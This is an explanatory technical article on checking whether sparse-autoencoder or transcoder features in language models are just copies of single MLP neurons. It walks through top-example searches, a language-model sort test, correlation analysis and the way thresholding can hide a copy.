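# How to test whether a sparse-autoencoder feature is just a single neuron

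## Neurons, learned features and the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. Each part is called a learned feature. It has an activation, which is a number that is zero on most pieces of text, and weights, which determine when the feature is active and what it contributes to the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. Researchers turned to SAEs because a language model's own neurons are often hard to interpret one at a time. But nothing in an SAE's training stops a learned feature from copying a neuron. Such a feature may be easy to interpret, but researchers could have found the same thing by searching through the neurons.

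*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, compared several of its features with the model's own neurons before presenting them as discoveries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available sets of learned features, of a type closely related to the SAE, and found near-copies of single neurons in all of them.

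### What a neuron is

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of input weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies the results by a matrix of output weights, and adds the product to the residual stream.

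A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of the layer, just after the nonlinear function. Its input weights determine how active it is on a given token. Its output weights form its write direction, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. In the simplest models, the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most recent open models use a gated version of the layer, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be positive or negative.

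Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no particular meaning. This doesn't work inside the MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a ReLU applied to rotated numbers gives different results. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a coordinate system like the MLP layer's a privileged basis. The architecture encourages the model's concepts to line up with the neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

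Some neurons do track a single property of the text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons in the Pythia language models, a family of open models of different sizes. They found one that is active on French text and nearly inactive elsewhere. To check that the models used such neurons, they fixed one at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%.

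A monosemantic neuron is active if and only if one particular property is present. The French neuron seems to be monosemantic, though Gurnee and colleagues stress that this is hard to prove. The neuron also fires on French names in English text, which may count as an exception. It could also respond to something so rare that no random sample of text would reveal it.

Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. We can therefore infer little about a text from the fact that this neuron is active.

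The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can fit grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, concepts interfere with one another. Interference matters less when each concept is absent from most text, since overlapping concepts then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had only two dimensions to represent five concepts. The networks represented only the two most important concepts when all five were frequently present, but represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like the same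 effect in the Pythia models. Three neurons in one layer are all active on the phrase "social security", and each is also active on many other things, but their sum separates the phrase almost perfectly from the other word pairs examined.

### How an SAE can end up copying a neuron

An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions. Bricken and colleagues start from the vector x of all the neuron activations in an MLP layer on one token, and approximate it as a sum:

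x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i (a direction of length 1), and fᵢ(x) is the activation of that feature on the token. The activations come from the encoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector b_d from its input, which the decoder adds back at the end, and multiplies the result by the matrix Wₑ. Row i of this matrix is the encoder vector of feature i. The autoencoder then adds a bias bₑ, with one number per feature, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts all these weights to keep both the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ, small. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with few features.

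Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (x₁, x₂, x₃) on a token, and there are no biases. A feature whose encoder and decoder vectors are both (0, 1, 0) is a copy of neuron 2, because its activation on every token is x₂. On a token with activations (0, 4, 0), for example, the feature's activation is 4 and it contributes (0, 4, 0) to the reconstruction.

The sparsity penalty can favour this outcome. Suppose the neurons are already sparse, so that usually only one is active at a time. The copy rebuilds (0, 4, 0) with a penalty of 4, ignoring the constant λ. An autoencoder with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) could rebuild the same vector by setting both features to 2.5, but its penalty would be 5. No choice of directions can rebuild the vector with a penalty below 4, because decoder vectors have length 1 and a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added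 together.

Now suppose that neurons 1 and 3 always fire together, as in (3, 0, 4). Representing this with two neuron copies would incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, whereas a single feature with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) would incur a penalty of only 5. So the penalty favours whichever directions describe the data most sparsely, whether or not they are neurons. Where the neurons themselves are sparse, those directions may be the neurons. A large dictionary (the usual name for a full set of learned features) also has room for both neuron copies and other features. With eight times as many features as neurons, it could hold a copy of every neuron and still have seven eighths of its features left.

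Shabalin and Piotrowski describe typical neuron activations in current open models as sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails, meaning they are close to zero on most tokens and very large on a few. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with more than 450,000 neurons, uses to make a verb agree with its subject. When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average activations, the model preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. Both results suggest that an SAE will often find neurons worth copying.

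### Four possible answers

"Is this feature just a neuron?" has more answers than yes and no, and four of them are worth keeping apart.

- The feature is a neuron. Its encoder and decoder vectors point along the weights of one neuron, and the two are active on much the same tokens.
- The feature is a thresholded version of a neuron. It follows one neuron but stays at zero when that neuron is only weakly active. In the three-neuron example, an encoder bias of −1 has this effect, because the feature's activation becomes ReLU(x₂ − 1).
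- The feature is a mix of a few neurons, like the three that together pick out "social security".
- The feature spreads over many neurons, dozens or hundreds, none of which resembles it closely.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish a feature that copies a neuron from one that keeps only the neuron's strong activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely matched to a neuron typically fire only about a third as often as the neuron does. Whether this difference matters depends on what the neuron responds to when its activation is low. In their tests, a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of a learned feature, but samples from its whole activation range were clearly less consistent. A feature that keeps only the strong activations may therefore be monosemantic even though its neuron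 is polysemantic. In that case, the autoencoder has isolated a meaning the neuron already had, and a researcher could have done much the same by ignoring the neuron's weak activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski use the colour red as an example of a feature that mixes a few neurons. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active. None of them was specific to the colour, but learned features that combined two to four neurons were. This is a modest but real discovery, because nobody inspecting the neurons one at a time would have found a unit for "red".

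The fourth answer is the one that motivated SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda still assumed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons. But Bricken and colleagues pointed out that small weights on many neurons might cancel the unwanted part of one neuron's activity. The feature's weights would then look widely spread, even though the feature amounted to a sharper version of that one neuron. Settling the question therefore requires looking at the feature's activations as well as its weights.

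An autoencoder can be working well even if one of its features turns out to be a neuron. If a neuron responds only to French, a good dictionary for that layer ought to contain a feature along that neuron's axis, and a dictionary that split French across several directions would describe the model less well. Bricken and colleagues allowed for this, noting that some features "might genuinely be neuron aligned". The worrying case is a feature that copies a polysemantic neuron along with all its unrelated meanings, because the autoencoder was supposed to separate them. Tests for neuron alignment do not distinguish between these cases. They bear on the narrower claim that the autoencoder revealed something invisible in the neurons, and on whether it was worth training.

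### Where the dictionary comes from

How to compare a feature with a neuron depends on where in the model researchers trained the dictionary. There are three common places.

The vector of MLP activations, the numbers between the layer's input weights and its output weights, is the easiest to work with because each coordinate is a neuron. A feature's decoder vector then lists how much of each neuron the feature contains, as in the three-neuron example.

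Other dictionaries use the MLP output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has a write direction in this space, although the coordinates themselves are not neurons. A researcher can measure the angle between a neuron's write direction and a feature's decoder vector. Identifying all the neurons that contribute to a feature is harder, because many different combinations of neurons can produce the same output. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons but its output vector has only 4,096 numbers.

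The third place is the residual stream, which holds the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has no neuron axes, so a feature's coordinates there don't show which neuron, if any, the feature matches. The feature may still be active on the same tokens as some neuron in a nearby layer, or point along that neuron's write direction.

Treating the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons can make neurons look worse than they are. Arora and colleagues observe that earlier comparisons with SAE features often did this. In their experiments on verb agreement, explaining the model's behaviour took about 100 times fewer units with MLP activations than with MLP outputs.

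A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. Instead of rebuilding its own input, it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so that it can replace the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues write it as

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

where x is now the vector that enters the MLP layer and z(x) holds the feature activations. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the true output, plus a sparsity penalty on z(x). A transcoder is thus itself an MLP layer, only much wider and with far fewer units active at a time. Its encoder vectors lie in the same space as the neurons' input weights, and its decoder vectors in the same space as their write directions. A transcoder feature can therefore match a neuron on both sides, which makes a stricter comparison possible than for an SAE trained on the MLP output alone.

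### The Arabic script feature

The best-documented case is a feature for Arabic script from the study by Bricken and colleagues. They chose a very small language model, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the predicted next token is approximately proportional to its activation, so the effect is easy to calculate. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its seed, the random starting point of training, to see whether the same features would appear.

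Each SAE was trained on about 8 billion vectors of MLP activations, taken after the ReLU, so each coordinate of a decoder vector corresponds to one neuron. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the detailed analysis covers one with 4,096, or eight per neuron. Of these 4,096 features, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

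The Arabic script feature is labelled A/1/3450, meaning feature 3450 in dictionary 1 of transformer A. It is active on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that share the script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues picked it partly because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, while most features have no such simple check.

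A neuron for Arabic script would not have been surprising in this model. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a neuron for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, in another one-layer model, although that model used an activation function designed to make neurons more monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues therefore wanted to rule out the possibility that the SAE feature was just "a particularly nice neuron".

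## Searching for neurons with the same top examples

The most direct way to test whether a feature is just a single neuron is to look for a neuron that responds to the same text. When the Arabic script feature is strongly active, the text is almost always in Arabic script. Such a neuron would therefore have Arabic script in nearly all of its top examples, the dataset texts on which it is most active. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of the model's neurons for Arabic script.

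### The procedure and the 2023 results

With 20 examples for each of 512 neurons, there are 10,240 texts to check, so the search needs a rule that a computer can apply. Such a rule is easy to write for scripts because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in a few fixed blocks of numbers and Hebrew characters in others. The computer searches each neuron's top examples for characters from the right blocks and counts the matches.

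Other concepts need more care. Bricken and colleagues defined DNA sequences as strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and base64 as strings of its 64 permitted characters. They wrote these rules to measure how specific their features were, but the same rules would work in a neuron search. Because the token "CAT" fits the DNA alphabet but also occurs in other text, they applied the DNA rule only to groups of at least two tokens. Their base64 rule was too broad because it also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. Where no simple rule exists, as for text about fantasy games, someone would have to read the examples.

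For Arabic, the search found one neuron, and only one of its 20 top examples was in Arabic script. Eighteen were in English and one was in Cyrillic. For Hebrew, the search found no neuron. For DNA, Bricken and colleagues report a narrower check of the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's decoder vector, whose top examples contained no DNA.

One match is far fewer than the 13 or so expected by chance in 10,240 random tokens, given that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. A neuron that copied the feature should have scored close to 20 out of 20, and none came close. The result also rules out the feature being a thresholded version of a single neuron, because a threshold removes a neuron's weak activations and leaves its top examples unchanged. It doesn't rule out a feature that combines several neurons, or one that isolates a meaning that some neuron responds to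 only moderately.

Neuron activations can be negative in models with gated MLP layers, so each neuron needs two lists of top examples, one for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units with separate meanings.

The answer also depends on the model. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each number in the layer by its softmax (its share of the total after exponentiation). A vector concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favors putting a concept on one neuron over spreading it across many.

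The base64 neuron mentioned earlier came from a one-layer SoLU model and appeared to fire specifically on base64 text. Its output weights were consistent with this, since they raised the probability of tokens typical of random mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. In the one-layer ReLU model of 2023, the neuron most similar to the base64 feature also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Because base64 had something close to its own neuron in only one of these models, a researcher has to repeat the search for every new model.

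### What 20 examples can miss

A neuron may respond to other things besides a given concept. If the concept accounts for a share p of the neuron's strongest activations, and the top 20 examples behave like random draws from those activations, the chance that none of the 20 contains the concept is (1 − p)²⁰.

| Share of the neuron's strongest activations | Chance that 20 examples miss the concept | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
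|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

If the share is 5%, for instance, the search misses the concept more than a third of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. By the same calculation, finding no match in 20 examples is good evidence only against shares above about 14%.

The problem can be worse than the formula suggests, because top examples are not random draws. If a neuron always activates at 3 on Arabic text and at 8 on Russian text, its top 20 examples will all be Russian, however often it fires on Arabic. Several top examples may also come from the same document or near-copies of it, and 20 such examples carry less information than 20 independent ones.

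Something like this seems to have happened in the 2023 model. The neuron whose activations best track the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. This is probably not the neuron the search found, because that one's top examples were mostly in English. Bricken and colleagues concluded that Arabic script would be "effectively invisible" to someone who analysed only the model's neurons. That seems right for someone browsing top examples, but at least one neuron carried some information about Arabic.

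The choice of texts matters as well. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an older Google language model using sentences from four collections. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the model's final-layer vector, not units of an MLP layer. The Quora questions that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

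Random directions looked just as meaningful as coordinates. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction then form a cluster of similar sentences, and which cluster depends on the collection.

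This result may not carry over fully to MLP neurons, whose coordinates the architecture does single out. Fixing the rule in advance also reduces the problem, since nobody can choose the pattern after seeing the sentences. But a fixed rule can't make up for missing text. A search through English novels would find no Arabic in any neuron's top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which is sensible for a neuron search too.

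### Neurons that look clean only at the top

Top examples can also mislead by making a polysemantic neuron seem to have a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues used them to test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically reading 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if one concept explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from roughly 35% to roughly 60%.

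Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. They also suspected that SoLU models kept other concepts in small activations, which a later normalisation step could scale back up. The base64 neuron may therefore have had other uses at low activation, although its output weights support the base64 reading independently of the examples.

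Bricken and colleagues changed their method for this reason. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. One of them then rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each interval out of 14, based on his confidence in an explanation, how well the active tokens and the promoted next tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it.

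An exact copy of a typical neuron in this model would also have scored about 0, so most of the features can't be such copies. The ratings are less informative about any single feature, because a few of the high scorers could be copies of unusually clean neurons. The features were also less clean at low activations. For example, when the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script.

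Some neurons have several meanings even among their top examples. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft explanations of the texts that most activate a neuron, split these into separate conditions and grouped similar ones. They counted an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in the layers they examined of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in those of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts may be somewhat high because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible pattern.

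Any such count depends on how finely one divides concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. A neuron search has the same difficulty, because the neuron for mixed non-English languages would fail a rule for Arabic but might pass a rule for "not English".

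A feature can inherit a mixture of meanings from its neuron. In the Gemma 3 4B example about the word "red", one of the three active neurons, number 5039, fires strongly on both "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that matches this neuron and mixes the same two meanings. A search for "red" would probably find the neuron, but a match on "red" alone doesn't show whether a given "red" feature is a copy of the neuron or something more specific. To find out, a researcher has to check whether "transparent" also appears among the feature's top examples.

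### The sort test

Having a person rate hundreds of intervals is slow. The sort test from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses a language model as the judge in a similar task. The judge gets examples that activate unit A, examples that activate unit B and one new example, and has to decide which unit the new example activates. Guessing would be right half the time, but the judge should do much better if each unit has a clear meaning.

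Shabalin and Piotrowski used this test to compare neurons with transcoder features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They gave the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts for each unit and ran 500 trials per setting. In one version, the excerpts were the ten with the highest activations. In the other, they sorted a unit's excerpts by activation, split them into ten groups of equal size and drew one from each group. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features in the first version but noticeably worse in the second.

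The 2026 test puts much more weight on weak activations than Bricken and colleagues' method did, because it samples from groups of equal size. Suppose a unit's maximum activation is 10, and 900 of its 1,000 activations are below 1. With ten groups of equal size, nine of the ten excerpts come from activations below 1, compared with only one for ten equal intervals, which are closer to what Bricken and colleagues used. The 2026 test still leaves out the very weakest activations, because Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron as active only when it was among the most active in its layer on that token.

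Some polysemantic units can also pass this test, because it measures whether two units are easy to tell apart. The earlier neuron, for example, responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the ten excerpts include all four of these distinctive kinds of text, a judge who then sees a Korean text can easily assign it to this neuron.

The result on top excerpts is more useful than the whole-range result for testing whether a feature is just a neuron. In this model, a clean set of top examples, which is how researchers usually present a feature, doesn't distinguish the feature from an ordinary neuron. A good score across the whole range is weaker evidence of novelty than it looks, because a thresholded copy of a neuron would also score higher than the neuron itself.

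### A search for 1,500 phrases

The 2023 searches covered only a few concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a much larger one using two-word phrases such as "social security", "prime factors" and "public health". They took 1,500 common phrases from a billion tokens of web text, choosing phrases whose two words occur together far more often than expected by chance. A computer can check for such a phrase as easily as for an Arabic character.

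For each phrase, the researchers collected 1,600 texts that contained it and 1,600 that contained only one of its two words in the relevant position. They then searched the model's first six layers for the single unit whose activation best separated the two groups. Finally, they checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most activated that unit.

In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases when the unit was a transcoder feature and for 0.0% when the unit was a neuron. In Qwen 3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were 21.7% for transcoder features and 0.6% for neurons.

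Yet the neurons were good at detecting the phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained probes, simple classifiers that use the activations of a few units to predict whether a text contains a phrase. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random text with the phrase a higher score than a random text without it. Probes built on neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, while guessing would give 0.5. This result appears to come from combining neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the mean AUC at each layer was between 0.85 and 0.89 for probes with one neuron, and between 0.98 and 0.99 for probes with eight.

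The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A neuron could have an activation of 2 on "social security", 0.5 on texts with only one of the words and 9 on legal citations. Its AUC for separating the phrase from the one-word texts would be 1, but its top examples would all be legal citations. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that a neuron is specific to a phrase, since the comparison texts may leave out whatever activates it most. Neurons can also carry information about a phrase that is absent from their top example, and a probe using eight neurons can find nearly all of that information.

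The 75.6% is not a direct measure of how much better the transcoder is, for two reasons. First, the result depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. The Qwen transcoder that reached 21.7% was trained so that smaller portions of its dictionary would also work on their own. A plain version with a similar AUC reached only 2.6%, and Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the gap more to the training method than to the quality of the features. Second, they checked only the unit that best detected each phrase. A different neuron might have had the phrase in its top example but been a worse detector, for instance because it responded to only some uses of the phrase. The 2023 search was more thorough here because it looked for the concept among the top examples of all the neurons.

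The near-zero figure for neurons doesn't hold for every kind of model either. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts per layer with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. For these neurons, the top example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, close to the figure for the better Qwen transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the larger number of neurons leaves room for more specific ones. The router may also contribute, since a neuron can fire only on tokens routed to its expert.

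## Correlating the feature with its most similar neuron

A neuron's top examples cover only a handful of tokens, so they can miss a concept that activates the neuron moderately. Correlation uses every token in a large sample, including those on which the feature or the neuron is inactive. Researchers record the activations of the feature and of every neuron on each token, then measure how closely each neuron's activation rises and falls with the feature's. They then examine the neuron with the highest correlation.

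### The formula and the procedure

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used it to compare neurons from separately trained models, and it works in the same way for a feature and a neuron:

r(f, n) = E[(f − μ_f)(n − μ_n)] / (σ_f σ_n)

Here f and n are the activations of the feature and the neuron on a token, μ_f and μ_n are their means, σ_f and σ_n are their standard deviations, and E is the average over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the feature's activation is an increasing linear function of the neuron's, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

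Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, so a neuron with activations up to 50 can correlate perfectly with a feature that never exceeds 5. This may be why Bricken and colleagues found correlation more reliable than picking the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's decoder vector. In their earlier experiments, they occasionally found a seemingly similar neuron using correlation that they did not find using the decoder vector, though this was rare.

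The calculation takes only one pass through the text. For each pair, a program keeps running totals of f, n, f², n² and fn, then computes the correlation from them.

The sample has to be large because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 0.03% of tokens, always with the same strength. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, it fires 30 times. If an unrelated neuron has one large spike in the whole sample, and it falls on one of those 30 tokens by chance, the correlation is about 1/√30, or 0.18. With 40 million tokens, the feature fires 12,000 times and the same coincidence produces a correlation below 0.01.

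Once the program has found the best neuron, a researcher reads examples from the neuron's whole activation range and draws a scatter plot with one point per token. The horizontal axis is the neuron's activation and the vertical axis is the feature's. If the feature is an exact copy of the neuron, the points form a straight line through the origin. If it is a thresholded copy, they lie along the horizontal axis up to the threshold and then turn upward. If the feature matches only one of the neuron's several meanings, some points rise with the neuron's activation while others stay on the horizontal axis even where the neuron is strongly active. Points high on the vertical axis, where the feature is active and the neuron is not, show that the feature also responds to something else.

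Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned features, publishes some of this information. Its guide, *SAE Features*, lists correlated neurons among the standard contents of a feature's page. It helps to check what the site means by a neuron, though, because on the page for one residual-stream feature from a small Pythia model, the listed "neurons" appear to be coordinates of the residual stream rather than units of an MLP layer.

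### Four features in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran the test over about 40 million tokens. The neuron most correlated with the Arabic script feature was neuron 489, which responds to a mix of non-English languages, and the scatter plot shows very little similarity between the two. They point out that it makes sense for the model to share a neuron among languages, because a passage is rarely in two languages at once and so the languages seldom interfere with one another.

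Neuron 489 was also the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of 0.10. The best match for the base64 feature was neuron 470, with a correlation of 0.18, but that neuron also responds to code and web addresses. The best match for the DNA feature was neuron 67, but DNA is only a tiny part of what activates it. Neuron 227 has the largest weight in the DNA feature's decoder vector, so the two ways of choosing a candidate can give different neurons.

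These correlations are low compared with those between the same features and the rules that identify each kind of text, which were 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The Hebrew feature correlates far more strongly with the Hebrew rule than with any neuron. The gap is smaller for base64, partly because the base64 rule was too broad.

Even a good feature does not correlate perfectly with its concept, because several features may each cover part of it. The main Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another feature does. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the last one. It would therefore correlate imperfectly even with a neuron that fired on all Arabic text.

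### Claude 3 Sonnet and the 0.3 threshold

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the test to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Every earlier MLP layer adds to this stream, so a feature there could reflect a single neuron in any of those layers. They took a random subset of features from a dictionary of about a million and correlated each with every neuron in those layers.

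Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also compared a random set of features with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in content. They concluded that the vast majority of features have no strongly correlated neuron.

The same result means that 18% of the features had a correlation above 0.3. If the subset was representative, about 190,000 features in the whole dictionary have a correlation that high. Whether this is a concern depends on how closely a feature matches a neuron at a correlation of 0.3.

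As an illustration, suppose a neuron responds to k concepts that are equally common and never occur together. Each appears on a small share q of tokens and activates the neuron at strength 1. A feature fires at strength 1 on just one of these concepts. The average of fn is then q, the feature's variance is about q, and the neuron's variance is about kq. For rare concepts the products of the averages are negligible, so

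r ≈ q / √(q · kq) = 1/√k

The correlation is 0.71 when the neuron responds to two concepts, including the feature's, and 0.50 when it responds to four. A correlation of 0.30 fits a neuron that responds to eleven. The base64 figure of 0.18 would fit about 31 concepts, and the Hebrew figure of 0.10 would fit 100.

The calculation extends to real concepts, which differ in frequency and strength. If the feature's activation is proportional to the neuron's on the feature's concept and zero elsewhere, the squared correlation is roughly the share of the neuron's total squared activation that falls on that concept. A correlation of 0.3 therefore means a share of about 9%.

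The formula also applies when a neuron responds to a single concept that the dictionary has split among several features. If three features each account for an equal share of the neuron's activity, each correlates with it at only 0.58, even though they are active only when the neuron is.

A feature with a correlation of 0.3 is usually far from an exact copy of its most similar neuron. The correlation is still much too high to be a coincidence, because over tens of millions of tokens even the best of a million unrelated neurons would normally have a correlation close to zero. But some relationship is to be expected, since the neurons and the features process the same text. The Sonnet result therefore doesn't show that features are surprisingly closely related to individual neurons, which would be the opposite of what Templeton and colleagues concluded.

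Gurnee and colleagues used a better baseline than pure chance. They made artificial units by mixing the activations of a layer's neurons with random weights, and found the highest correlation with any of these units. They subtracted this from the highest correlation with a real neuron and called the difference the excess correlation. If many neurons in a layer become somewhat more active on code, a feature for code will also correlate with some of the random mixtures, so its correlation with any one neuron is weak evidence of a special link. But an exact copy of a neuron correlates perfectly with that neuron and usually only weakly with mixtures of thousands of neurons.

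Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT2-medium with four other training runs of the same model and found that only 1,253 of its 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later used the same 0.5 with a sample of 5 million tokens. A similar baseline for the Sonnet features would show how much of a correlation of 0.3 depends on the individual neuron.

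It would also help to know how the correlations are distributed within the 18%. Features at 0.35 and 0.95 are both above 0.3, but only the second is likely to be a copy of a neuron.

Reading a matched neuron's examples can show whether a particular feature is a copy of it. If a feature fires on discussions of brain science and its best neuron fires on brain science, recipes and legal notices, the feature is narrower than the neuron. But inspecting a random set of features can't rule out a small group of copies. If 1% of the dictionary, or about 10,000 features, were copies, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Starting with the features that have the highest correlations would be more informative.

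### How a threshold hides a copy

A low correlation can mean that the feature and the neuron respond to different things, but it can also occur when the feature is just a thresholded version of the neuron.

As a second example, suppose a neuron's activation n follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so larger values are rarer. This is a rough but reasonable choice. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a mixture of Laplace distributions, which fall off exponentially on both sides of their peak, fit the activations of one neuron in Gemma 3 4B better than a bell curve did.

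Let the feature be f = ReLU(n − t), which ignores everything below a threshold t. It fires on a share p = e^(−t) of tokens. When it fires, its activation again follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its overall average is therefore p and its variance is 2p − p². The covariance of f and n is p(t + 1), and the neuron's variance is 1, so the correlation is

r = p(t + 1) / √(2p − p²) = (t + 1)√p / √(2 − p)

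| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Threshold t | Correlation with its neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.03% | 8.1 | 0.11 |

The feature in this example depends on only one neuron, yet its correlation with that neuron falls to 0.18 when the feature fires on one token in a thousand. Most of the neuron's variation lies below the threshold, where the feature is always zero. If the neuron's activations had a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, the correlation would be higher, because a few very large activations would dominate the variation in both the neuron and the feature.

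A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out a thresholded copy. In the Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 of the roughly one million features were active on an average token, so the average feature fired on less than 0.03% of tokens. In the exponential example, a thresholded copy that fires this rarely would have a correlation of about 0.11, which would put it well within the 82% in the Sonnet result.

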